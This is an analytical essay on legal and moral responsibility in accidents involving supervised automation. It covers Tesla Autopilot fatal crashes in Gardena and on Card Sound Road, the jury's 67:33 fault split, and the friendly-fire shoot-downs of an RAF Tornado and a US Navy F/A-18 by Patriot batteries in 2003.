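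The dispute over visibility affects Vasquez's responsibility more than Uber's. If Green is right that even an attentive operator would have hit Herzberg, Vasquez could not have prevented the death by watching the road, although she could still be guilty of endangerment. The case against Uber over Volvo's braking system would remain, because that system did not depend on what the operator could see.

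## Tesla Autopilot crashes: a driver's conviction and a divided jury verdict

Uber paid Vasquez to watch an experimental car, but most people who supervise driving automation do it in a car they bought. In 2019, Tesla's Autopilot controlled the car's speed, kept its distance from the vehicle ahead and steered it within its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes such a system as Level 2, which means the driver has to watch the road and respond to hazards the whole time. That year, two drivers with Autopilot on went through junctions without stopping and killed people. A California court convicted one of them. In Florida, a civil jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the other driver and the rest to Tesla.

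### Gardena

On 29 December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine service driver, left a freeway in Gardena, California, in a Tesla Model S. He ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. According to Krisher and Dazio (2022), he appeared to be the first driver in the United States to face felony charges over a fatal crash that happened while the driver was using a partially automated driving system.

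Aziz Riad first pleaded not guilty, but in May 2023 he pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, Fortune (2023) reported, but the judge gave him probation that June, and he later had to pay $23,000 in restitution. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash* gives the term as two years, with conditions that included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, and up to four years in prison if he broke them.

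Aziz Riad's conviction goes further than Vasquez's, which was for creating a risk, because it treats his driving as the cause of two deaths. But he too avoided a trial, and much less is public about the last few seconds before his crash than about hers. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision* reports a Tesla engineer's testimony that the brakes never came on. It is less clear where Riad was looking or what warnings he had.

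The speed alone gives a rough estimate of the last effective moment. If the car could slow at 0.8 to 0.9 g, which is typical of a dry road, the formula applied to Tempe puts that moment about 2 seconds before impact. A supervisor who took 2.4 seconds to respond, like those in Merat and Jamson's simulator, would have had to notice the red light from nearly 500 feet away. That distance is a reconstruction, but noticing a traffic light from that far away is not demanding. The driver also didn't need to see the Civic, because a red light requires stopping whether or not anyone is crossing, so stopping was the right plan in every scenario he could not rule out.

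One victim's spouse blamed both Aziz Riad and Tesla, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). The criminal case could not settle Tesla's responsibility, because prosecutors had charged only Riad, the driver.

### The last minute on Card Sound Road

Eight months before the Gardena crash, on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. Near the end of the trip he took Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends in a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people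 standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) set out the agreed facts before the trial. The timeline below combines those facts with the data that Tesla (2025) described when it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict.

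| Seconds before impact | Car | McGee |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Displays a message that cruise control will not brake | Pressing the accelerator |
| 20 to 0 | Registers hands on the wheel | Holding the wheel and pressing the accelerator |
| About 11 | 1,000 feet away, at 62 mph | Would have a clear view of the junction if he were watching the road |
| While he reaches for the phone | Detects the stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe; gives no audible alert and does not brake | Looking down |
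| 1.65 | Autopilot shuts off and displays an alert | Has not braked |

The two sides counted the warnings differently. According to one passage of the order, McGee received no alert after the message 66 seconds before the crash, although another passage mentions an alert at 1.65 seconds. Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. Both accounts could be nearly right if most of the warnings Tesla counted came in the nine seconds before the 66-second message. McGee would then have driven for over a minute, and about a mile, with no warning except the alert at 1.65 seconds.

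That final alert came too late for McGee to stop. On the same braking assumptions as for Gardena, a car at 62 mph can stop in time only if the driver is braking fully by 1.6 to 1.8 seconds before impact. If a supervising driver takes 2.4 seconds to respond, McGee had to be looking at the road about 4 seconds before impact. He conceded that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which would have given him about 7 seconds more than he needed. Visibility therefore hardly matters in this case, although it is the main issue in the argument over Tempe.

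McGee's plan was also simpler than Vasquez's. Vasquez could not tell whether her car would brake for a pedestrian, while McGee testified that he knew his car would not stop for stop signs and that stopping was his job. He had driven this road dozens of times, braking at the junction himself each time. He therefore had no reason to wait to see what the car would do, and stopping there would have been right even if the far side of the road had been empty. He had informed ability until about 4 seconds before impact, and he could have kept it by leaving the phone on the floor.

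McGee thought that with Autopilot on, his car would stop for a parked car, which may have made looking down seem safer than it was. Tesla's messages did little to correct this belief. Each time he switched on the steering, the car displayed an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual, available on the touchscreen, was more specific, and restricted Autopilot's steering to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. According to Tesla, McGee admitted he never read it. He had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of drivers using it without their hands.

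### What the two sides argued

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had told the emergency operator that he dropped his phone and wasn't looking. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash. Tesla also tested highly rated 2019 cars with driver assistance and reported that none could have avoided the collision.

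The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had erred before the crash by selling a car that let McGee use Autopilot on this road, did too little to make him watch the road, and did not brake when he failed to. The jury heard a separate argument about how Tesla had described Autopilot to its customers.

The manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. After investigating an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB had recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. At trial, Tesla argued that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it by location. Cadillac's system, unlike Tesla's, let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

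Industry custom is a fair defence against the claim that buyers expected such a restriction, but a weaker one against the claim that Tesla could have prevented the crash, since Cadillac had shown that the restriction was possible. However, the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. McGee would probably have been slower to reach for the phone if he had been steering, but nobody could prove that he would have left it on the floor.

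The car monitored the driver by checking for hands on the wheel. In McGee's three months of ownership, Autopilot locked him out for inattentive driving 23 times, each called a "strikeout". He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

Tesla said that only four cars at the time monitored drivers with cameras, and that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. The second point helps the plaintiffs at least as much as Tesla, because McGee could satisfy the check by keeping his hands on the wheel while looking at the floor. Missy Cummings, whose simulator study Green cites in his critique of the Tempe investigation, testified for the plaintiffs. She thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have suspended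 McGee from Autopilot that day. This is the plaintiffs' best argument, because Tesla had already recorded McGee's misuse many times.

**Braking.** The car had detected the Tahoe, and Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly showed jurors video of the detections. Tesla explained that the detections came from "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. In 2019, emergency braking responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, and extending it would have made cars brake for things that were not there. Moore never firmly stated that the brakes should have come on, and the two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled them. Without better evidence on that point, the braking argument was the plaintiffs'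 weakest.

**Marketing.** Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people. The US road safety regulator later called the name misleading, and in a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. But McGee knew that the car was not self-driving, and there was no evidence that he had heard the optimistic predictions of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the name confused users. The marketing evidence is more useful for judging what Tesla should have expected of its customers in general than for explaining what McGee did.

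### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla owed only its share of the compensation, $42.6 million, which brought its total to about $243 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). McGee was not a defendant and does not pay his share.

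The percentages may also affect the punitive damages. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla says a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is a multiple of all the compensation. If Tesla is right, McGee's 67% share of the responsibility saves it about $86 million in compensation and $71 million in punitive damages.

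Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision released 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

Tesla's supporters filed briefs in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve such a punishment when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others, and will discourage manufacturers from offering any.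 That is a serious objection to liability for the missing braking, but a weaker one to liability for weak monitoring, because a Level 2 system needs an attentive driver to be safe.

### What the percentages measure

A jury's percentages look like Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, which depend on how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given party. The calculations here are a reconstruction. Let *D* mean that McGee brakes in time, and *T* that the car has a feature that would have prevented the crash:

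> Crash = ¬*D* ∧ ¬*T*

Both were false. Making either one true prevents the crash without any other change, so McGee and Tesla each have a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees need not add up to 1, but scaling them so that they do gives a 50:50 split.

Other assumptions about the car give other splits. For example, stopping the car may have required both a camera that detected McGee looking down and brakes that overrode his foot on the accelerator. Tesla's omission of each feature then has a degree of 1/2, because the other omission would have to change first. The table counts Tesla once, using the degree of any one of its omissions.

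| What would have prevented the crash, apart from McGee braking | McGee | Tesla | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 1 | 50:50 |
| Two features together | 1 | 1/2 | 67:33 |
| Three features together | 1 | 1/3 | 75:25 |
| Nothing Tesla could have added | 1 | 0 | 100:0 |

The second row matches the verdict exactly. The Shapley value, which Yazdanpanah and colleagues use to divide responsibility, gives the same split if separate teams at Tesla controlled the two features. McGee and the two teams can join a group in six orders. In four of them, the group first becomes able to prevent the crash when McGee joins. Each team makes that difference in one of the other two orders, so McGee gets 4/6 of the responsibility and Tesla gets 2/6.

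The agreement is a coincidence. If the two teams count as one company, the Shapley value goes back to 50:50, although nothing about the crash has changed. Tesla's share in the table also falls as the number of features it needed to add rises, whereas jurors would presumably think worse of Tesla for leaving out three necessary safeguards than for leaving out one.

The jury divided fault, meaning how far each party's conduct fell short of what it should have been. Parking the Tahoe beyond the junction was a but-for cause of the death, with a degree of 1, because without it the car would have had nothing to push into Benavides Leon. But McGee's and Tesla's shares of the fault add up to 100%, so the jury assigned none to her or Angulo, who did nothing wrong by standing next to a parked car.

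The 33% also cannot be the probability that Tesla's design caused the crash. As Tesla pointed out, Florida law requires a verdict for the defendant if the evidence on causation is evenly balanced or favors the defendant. A jury that thought there was a one-in-three chance that better design would have saved Benavides Leon should have awarded nothing. The jurors had to find that Tesla's failings were probably a cause before deciding how much of the fault was Tesla's.

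The jury assigned Tesla the smaller share of fault but also made a severe finding about its conduct. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, quotes the jury instruction on punitive damages, which defined gross negligence as a conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety or rights of others. A company can show such disregard and still be less at fault for a particular crash than a driver who was looking at the floor. This weakens the Washington Legal Foundation's argument, because the percentages compare the two parties' fault, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved.

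The verdict doesn't show how the jurors arrived at Tesla's 33% share of the fault, because they gave one figure for several theories of what Tesla had done wrong. They had also heard accusations that Tesla concealed the car's data after the crash, and Tesla says those accusations turned the jurors against it.

### When the operator is a customer

Uber could train and dismiss its operators. Tesla had no such authority over McGee, but in one respect it knew more about him than Uber knew about Vasquez, because its system automatically recorded his misuse. Tesla could have written a rule to suspend any driver with too many strikeouts, without anyone having to review the driver's record.

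Such a rule comes close to meeting De Giacomo and colleagues' test for inexcusable responsibility, which requires an alternative that was at least as good whatever else happened. Tesla would reply that Autopilot makes driving safer, so suspending a driver from using it adds risk. That may be true for attentive drivers, but it is hard to believe of a man whom the system had locked out about once every four days.

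The law also treats a customer's knowledge differently from an employee's. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. This test depends on what buyers in general believe about the product, so marketing can count against a manufacturer even if the driver in the crash never saw it. When the driver is an employee, the inquiry is about what the company told her and what it required of her.

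An untrained customer also has a better excuse for misjudging what the automation can do, but only for mistakes that training would have corrected. Neither McGee nor Aziz Riad needed an employer to teach him to stop at a stop sign or a red light, since every licensed driver has that duty in any car.

The excuse would matter much more for a customer who was watching the road, saw a parked car ahead and waited for Autopilot to brake. His belief about the system would be the main reason he did nothing, and a manufacturer that had encouraged it would deserve more than a third of the fault.

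## The Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery in March 2003

The Patriot crew who shot down Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 were watching their display, unlike the operators in Tempe and on Card Sound Road, who were looking down when they should have been watching the road. But the display showed a missile that did not exist. Whether the crew could have saved the two airmen depends on what they could have found out in about a minute, and on whether any plan would have been safe while they did not know if the missile was real.

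### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists mainly of a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station, the truck-mounted shelter where the crew sit. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, describes how these work together. The radar detects and tracks objects, and the battery assesses each one as unknown, friendly or hostile. It may engage those it assesses as hostile. A computer in the control station sends a launcher the command to fire, then steers the missile towards the target until the missile's seeker finds it. A battalion headquarters normally oversees several batteries through data links.

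Classifying a track means working out what kind of object it is, and identifying it means working out whose it is. The computer classifies objects largely by how they fly. Identification relies heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe), which has five modes. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and Mode 4, an encrypted one. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply.

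For anti-radiation missiles, classification and the IFF check overlapped. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot system used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for recognising hostile missiles. A crew who saw the missile symbol and then got no answer to an IFF check might think they had two separate pieces of evidence, even though the same failed transponder had contributed to both.

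How much the crew decide depends on the operating mode. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the battery fires in semi-automatic mode only if the crew authorise it, while in automatic mode it fires unless they stop it. They can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is more likely, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

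The Patriot crew probably authorised the shot at ZG710. The British board of inquiry wrote that the crew launched the missile and had time to decide whether to engage, and *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes the operators as "in the loop". However, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war largely automatic. Doing nothing would have killed the aircrew in automatic mode but saved them in semi-automatic mode. The Patriot crew could have brought about either outcome in both modes, so uncertainty about the mode does not change what they were able to do. It might matter to a court, which could treat failing to stop a launch less severely than ordering one.

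### The last descent

Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator, were flying the second of a pair of Tornados back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Ground crew had tested the IFF before the engines started, and the aircrew had checked its switches as they returned to Kuwaiti airspace. They began their descent from 23,000 feet, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The Patriot missile struck at 17,938 feet, at 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March. It was still 22 March in Greenwich Mean Time, so accounts differ on the date.

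The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. It had no role in shooting down aircraft, but its rules allowed it to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. ZG710's descent matched the computer's criteria for such a missile, which were very broad because they covered types from around the world. The battery interrogated the track in Mode 4 and got no reply. It could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

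The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, gives the same figure and also reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. The figures are compatible, but the other two minutes would have to cover the IFF checks, any delay before the decision, and the missile's flight. Neither account breaks the time down, and The Cove cites no source for the three minutes, so the board's figure is more reliable.

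### Firing, holding fire and waiting

A model of the crew's decision needs at least two histories, one in which an anti-radiation missile is flying towards the radar and another in which a friendly aircraft whose IFF transponder is not working is descending to land. The crew would see the same symbol and receive no IFF reply in either case, so they could not distinguish the two histories. The model is a reconstruction, and it counts the loss of either the aircraft or the battery as harm.

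| Plan | Incoming missile | Friendly aircraft with a dead IFF |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | The Patriot should destroy it | The aircrew die |
| Never fire | It hits the radar and may kill the crew | The aircrew live |
| Wait, then fire at the last safe moment if the symbol is unchanged | The Patriot should destroy it | The aircrew live if the symbol changes in time |
| Fire at once, then abort if the symbol changes | The Patriot should destroy it | The aircrew live if the symbol changes before the Patriot arrives |

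Each of the first two plans fails in one history, even if the Patriot never misses, so the crew was in the same position as the nurse at time 1. Waiting is like measuring the flow, because it might reveal which history is the real one. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 if the crew had waited.

Whether waiting avoids both harms depends on the timing. Let *R* be the time at which the computer would reclassify the aircraft, *D* the latest launch that could still stop a real missile, and *F* the Patriot's flight time, with *R* and *D* measured from the first classification. Then:

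> Waiting avoids both harms if *R* < *D*
>
> Waiting, and staying ready to abort after the launch, avoids both if *R* < *D* + *F*

The board's summary gives no figure for *R* or *D*. The Patriot crew did not abort, so the symbol presumably did not change before the missile reached the Tornado, or changed too late for them to react. To avoid the shoot-down, they would have had to hold fire longer, and the question is how much longer they could safely have waited.

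The Times puts the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery at impact, which it calls a minute's flying time. That would mean a speed of 960 mph, which is faster than sound and unlikely for an aircraft coming in to land. At 500 mph, a more plausible speed, the Tornado was nearly two minutes away. If the crew had fired a minute later, the Patriot would have intercepted it about 8 miles from the battery. A crew facing a real missile at that speed might have been able to wait that long. But BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) gives the 16 miles as the distance to the airbase. If that is right, the distance to the battery is unknown, and so is the time the crew had to spare.

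Even if the crew had time to wait, they probably didn't know that waiting would help. The board described them as fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Nothing in the board's summary suggests they knew that an aircraft coming in to land might temporarily look like a missile. They could not rule out a third history, in which a friendly aircraft keeps its missile symbol past the last safe moment and a crew that waits still fires at it. They therefore lacked informed ability, even though waiting would probably have worked in the actual history.

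Most of the formal definitions of responsibility have the same result for the crew as for the nurse at time 1. Firing was a but-for cause of the deaths, and the crew is responsible under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition but not under those of Naumov and Tao or of Baier and colleagues.

De Giacomo and colleagues' test for inexcusable responsibility is harder to apply, because it depends on whether waiting was at least as good as firing at once, whatever the object was. If firing early leaves time for a second shot when the first misses, waiting could lose that second chance, and the crew have an excuse. If they could have waited a while without losing anything, they are inexcusably responsible under the test. That verdict seems unfair to people whose army had trained them to engage early. It better fits whoever knew, or should have worked out, how long a crew could safely wait and did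 not teach them.

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, has argued for a similar kind of waiting. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes his case for "tactical patience", in which an unmanned system accepts more danger to itself to get a better look at a possible threat. This approach suits a Patriot battery less well because its crew share the danger. Still, commanders could decide that risking a battery is sometimes better than risking an aircraft, and they can do so before a crew has only a minute to act.

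### What else the crew could have tried

The crew could also have asked battalion headquarters whether the track was friendly. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, thinks the relay was too slow for that, but he infers this from how it worked and gives no measured delay. He is probably right if the crew had only a minute, but a call seems more likely to have worked if they could have used most of The Cove's three minutes.

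They could also have looked for the other Tornado. According to The Cove, the lead aircraft's IFF was working, and the battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement. A friendly aircraft flying close to the supposed missile would have given the crew reason to doubt that it was a missile. But it is unclear whether the crew's display showed the lead aircraft, or how far ahead it was.

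A more drastic option was to switch off the radar. The Tornado would then have landed safely, and a real anti-radiation missile might have missed without a signal to home in on. But some missiles can continue towards the signal's last known position, and the battery would have been unable to detect threats to the troops it was supposed to be protecting. The board's summary does not discuss this option. Switching off the radar does not give the crew informed ability either, unless they could count on it to defeat any missile they might face.

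### The aircrew's two histories

Main and Williams faced a similar problem in the air. Their cockpit would have looked the same whether their IFF was working or had failed, because the most likely fault, a power supply failure, could occur without triggering the warning light.

Following the failed-IFF procedure on every flight would have been a uniform strategy, but an impractical one, like braking blindly in Tempe. It might also have been unsafe, because the board found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

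They could instead have asked a controller by radio whether their IFF was replying, and used the procedure if it was not. This check would have been their equivalent of measuring the flow. The senior officer who reviewed the board's findings recommended making it compulsory after every take-off. The check would probably have exposed the fault in time, since the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had replied to any interrogation during the mission.

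Whether the aircrew had informed ability therefore depends on whether the procedure, as written, would have kept them away from the battery or identified them to it. Even if it would have, they do not seem to have done anything wrong, since they made every check their orders required and had no reason to suspect a fault.

Other people had a better chance of noticing that ZG710 was not replying to IFF interrogations. A British unit equipped with Rapier, a short-range air-defence missile, regularly checked the IFF of aircraft leaving the base. It did not report ZG710 or log a fault. The IFF may have been working at take-off, or the unit may never have interrogated the aircraft. McCarthy points out that controllers commonly interrogate aircraft entering their airspace, and recommends finding out why nobody reported the lack of replies. The Cove adds that air traffic control had cleared ZG710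 to land. If so, at least one controller knew that the aircraft was friendly while the Patriot crew were treating it as a missile.

### Decisions made with more than a minute to spare

The crew and the controller had distributed knowledge that the track was a friendly aircraft, because the crew could have identified it with the controller's information. But they had no quick way to pool what they knew, and the people who could have provided a way had made their decisions earlier.

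McCarthy uses a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson to examine what people at each level of command believed and what they could control. The table combines his analysis with the findings of the British board and the Defense Science Board.

| Who | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battalion headquarters | The battery had no data link | Send Mode 1 codes and narrower missile criteria by voice, or limit when the battery could fire |
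| Those who set the missile criteria | The criteria covered weapons from around the world | Restrict them to the threat from Iraq |
| Air command | The heights and speeds it had published for returning aircraft | Plan routes around the batteries' likely arcs of fire |
| Land command | It had a liaison team with the air command | Give batteries a fuller picture of friendly aircraft |
| Combined headquarters in Qatar | Aircraft and batteries shared the same airspace | Require better IFF checks and closer coordination |
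| RAF wing at Ali Al Salem | Its ground check covered only Mode 4 | Check the other modes, and check replies in flight |
| US military | Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises | Fix it, or add other protection such as safe return corridors |

The battalion had the options most similar to the crew's. McCarthy writes that the crew could have typed both the codes and the narrower criteria into the system by hand, but someone had to give them to the crew. The battery was deliberately allowed to operate without its data link so that the troops would have some protection from missiles. McCarthy could not establish whether anyone at the battalion had weighed the risk to friendly aircraft.

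Some of these changes would have helped more than others. Loading the missing Mode 1 codes would have made no difference if the power supply failure disabled the whole transponder, because a transponder with no power cannot reply in any mode. The board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, and McCarthy treats Mode 1 as a second check in case Mode 4 fails.

Narrower criteria for classifying targets as missiles look more promising, because they could have kept the missile symbol off the display even if the Tornado's IFF had failed. They would also have made it easier to miss a real missile of an unexpected type. Routing the Tornado away from the battery would have avoided that trade-off. The rules of engagement could also have helped, for instance by requiring an isolated battery to get confirmation before firing, though a slow relay could then have left it defenceless against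 a real attack.

The people at these levels were also far better placed to estimate the odds. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days of war. If, for illustration, one sortie in 10,000 had a dead IFF and descended like an anti-radiation missile, about four flights would have looked like missiles during the war. The Times reports that no anti-radiation missiles were fired at coalition ground systems. Nobody could have known that on the third day of the air campaign, but planners knew that friendly aircraft would be very common and could have asked how often one might be mistaken for a missile.

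The general danger was familiar, though the exact combination of circumstances may have been "unique", as the Ministry of Defence described it (Flight International, 2004). About 60 Patriot batteries were deployed, and the Defense Science Board put their possible encounters with friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare failure could lead to a death. The same reasoning applied to Uber's fleet. Hawley called the 2003 shoot-downs "incidents waiting to happen" and says that in 1992, after anecdotal reports of near misses in the first Gulf War, he warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode.

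### The official findings

The American and British inquiries shared evidence and published their results on the same day in May 2004. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Investigators did not find the crew negligent, and nobody was charged or disciplined.

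The British board blamed no individual either. It named eight groups of contributory factors:

- the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
- the rules for engaging them
- Patriot firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's autonomous operation
- Patriot IFF procedures
- the fault in ZG710's IFF
- aircraft routing and airspace control
- orders and instructions

The first five factors concern Patriot, and only one concerns the Tornado's equipment. The American announcement instead attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Both are reasonable accounts of but-for causes, since the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But the American account leaves out most of what the Army could have changed.

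The British board took 12 months to finish. The *Twenty-First Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Public Accounts attributes the delay to a study of the aircraft's IFF by QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and to difficulty getting American technical data in a usable format. When the board finished, the power failure was still only the most likely explanation.

Andrew Walker, an Oxford coroner, was blunter at the inquest in October 2006, calling the deaths "entirely avoidable". He criticised the crew's training and the decision to put an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path. The Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'* reports that he blamed a series of "glaring failures". He recorded a narrative verdict, which describes how someone died without choosing a label such as accident or unlawful killing.

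The coroner's conclusion is compatible with clearing the crew, because the people who could most easily have avoided the deaths were not in the control station. The formal analysis supports the finding of no negligence only for the crew, not for their superiors. A crew can follow faulty procedures perfectly, and neither published finding settles whether anyone was negligent in writing them. The crew had the fewest options, like the only person convicted in Tempe, and were rightly cleared, but nobody else had to answer for the decisions that had limited those options.

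Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before firing, but this did not prevent the loss of a US Navy aircraft eleven days later. According to Brookings, a more recent Army manual allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly ones. Crews may still choose automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. The manual-mode rule would not have protected ZG710, because the computer had classified it as a missile.

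## The Navy F/A-18 shot down eleven days later

After a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until a person made them ready. Just after midnight on 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a bombing run near Karbala, in central Iraq. An officer on the ground, believing that an Iraqi ballistic missile was in the air, told a Patriot battery to ready its launchers. The battery immediately fired two missiles, which killed White. There was no ballistic missile and, according to Hawley, the officer had not meant the battery to fire.

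### The F-16 and the new instructions

A day after the Tornado's loss, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. The battery's radar had locked on to the jet, the Associated Press reported, and the pilot responded with an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had mistaken the Tornado for this kind of missile the night before.

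The pilot had the crew's identification problem in reverse. He knew that a radar was tracking him, but not whose it was. Waiting could get him killed if it was Iraqi, but firing could kill its operators if it was American. Pilots had a way to find out. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes them releasing chaff, manoeuvring hard and calling the airborne radar planes to get a Patriot crew to break its lock. But calling took time, and learning that the radar was American was no longer much comfort. Another F-16 pilot was pleased that there was now "one radar they can't target us with any more". The Air Force maintained that the pilot who fired had not known the radar was a Patriot's.

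*Army of None* reports that the Army responded to the two incidents by switching crews to semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles. The launchers were also on standby, so firing at one of these missiles took two human decisions. Batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles because those leave much less time to react. Firing at one took a single decision, to bring the launchers to "ready" (some accounts call it "operate").

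### From a false track to a launch

The fullest account of that night is *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had been embedded with the Patriot battalion involved. Riggs had left before the shoot-down and relies on unnamed sources for it, so his account of the launch is weaker than his account of the preceding weeks, which he witnessed.

The batteries supporting the advance on Baghdad were lined up along the highway rather than spread over an area, and their radars probably interfered with each other. One battery's crew saw a ballistic missile on their display and reported it to the battalion's command post. Seconds later, a second crew, in Echo Battery nearer the front, saw one too. Their display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at their own position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central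 Command's summary, which found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The battalion's tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the command post, then gave the order that Hawley quotes as "Bring your launchers to ready." White saw two flashes through his night-vision equipment, reported them by radio and tried to evade. His father said the missiles reached White in under ten seconds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

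| Who | What they saw | What they seem to have intended | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders above the battalion | Reports of the Tornado and F-16 incidents | A second look before any launch | Automatic mode for ballistic missiles |
| Tactical director | Two batteries reporting the same missile | To prepare to fire, according to Hawley | The order, and perhaps the missiles in flight |
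| Echo Battery's crew | A missile heading for them, and friendly aircraft in the area | To carry out the order | The change to "ready", and the missiles in flight |
| White | Two flashes | To evade | Nothing |

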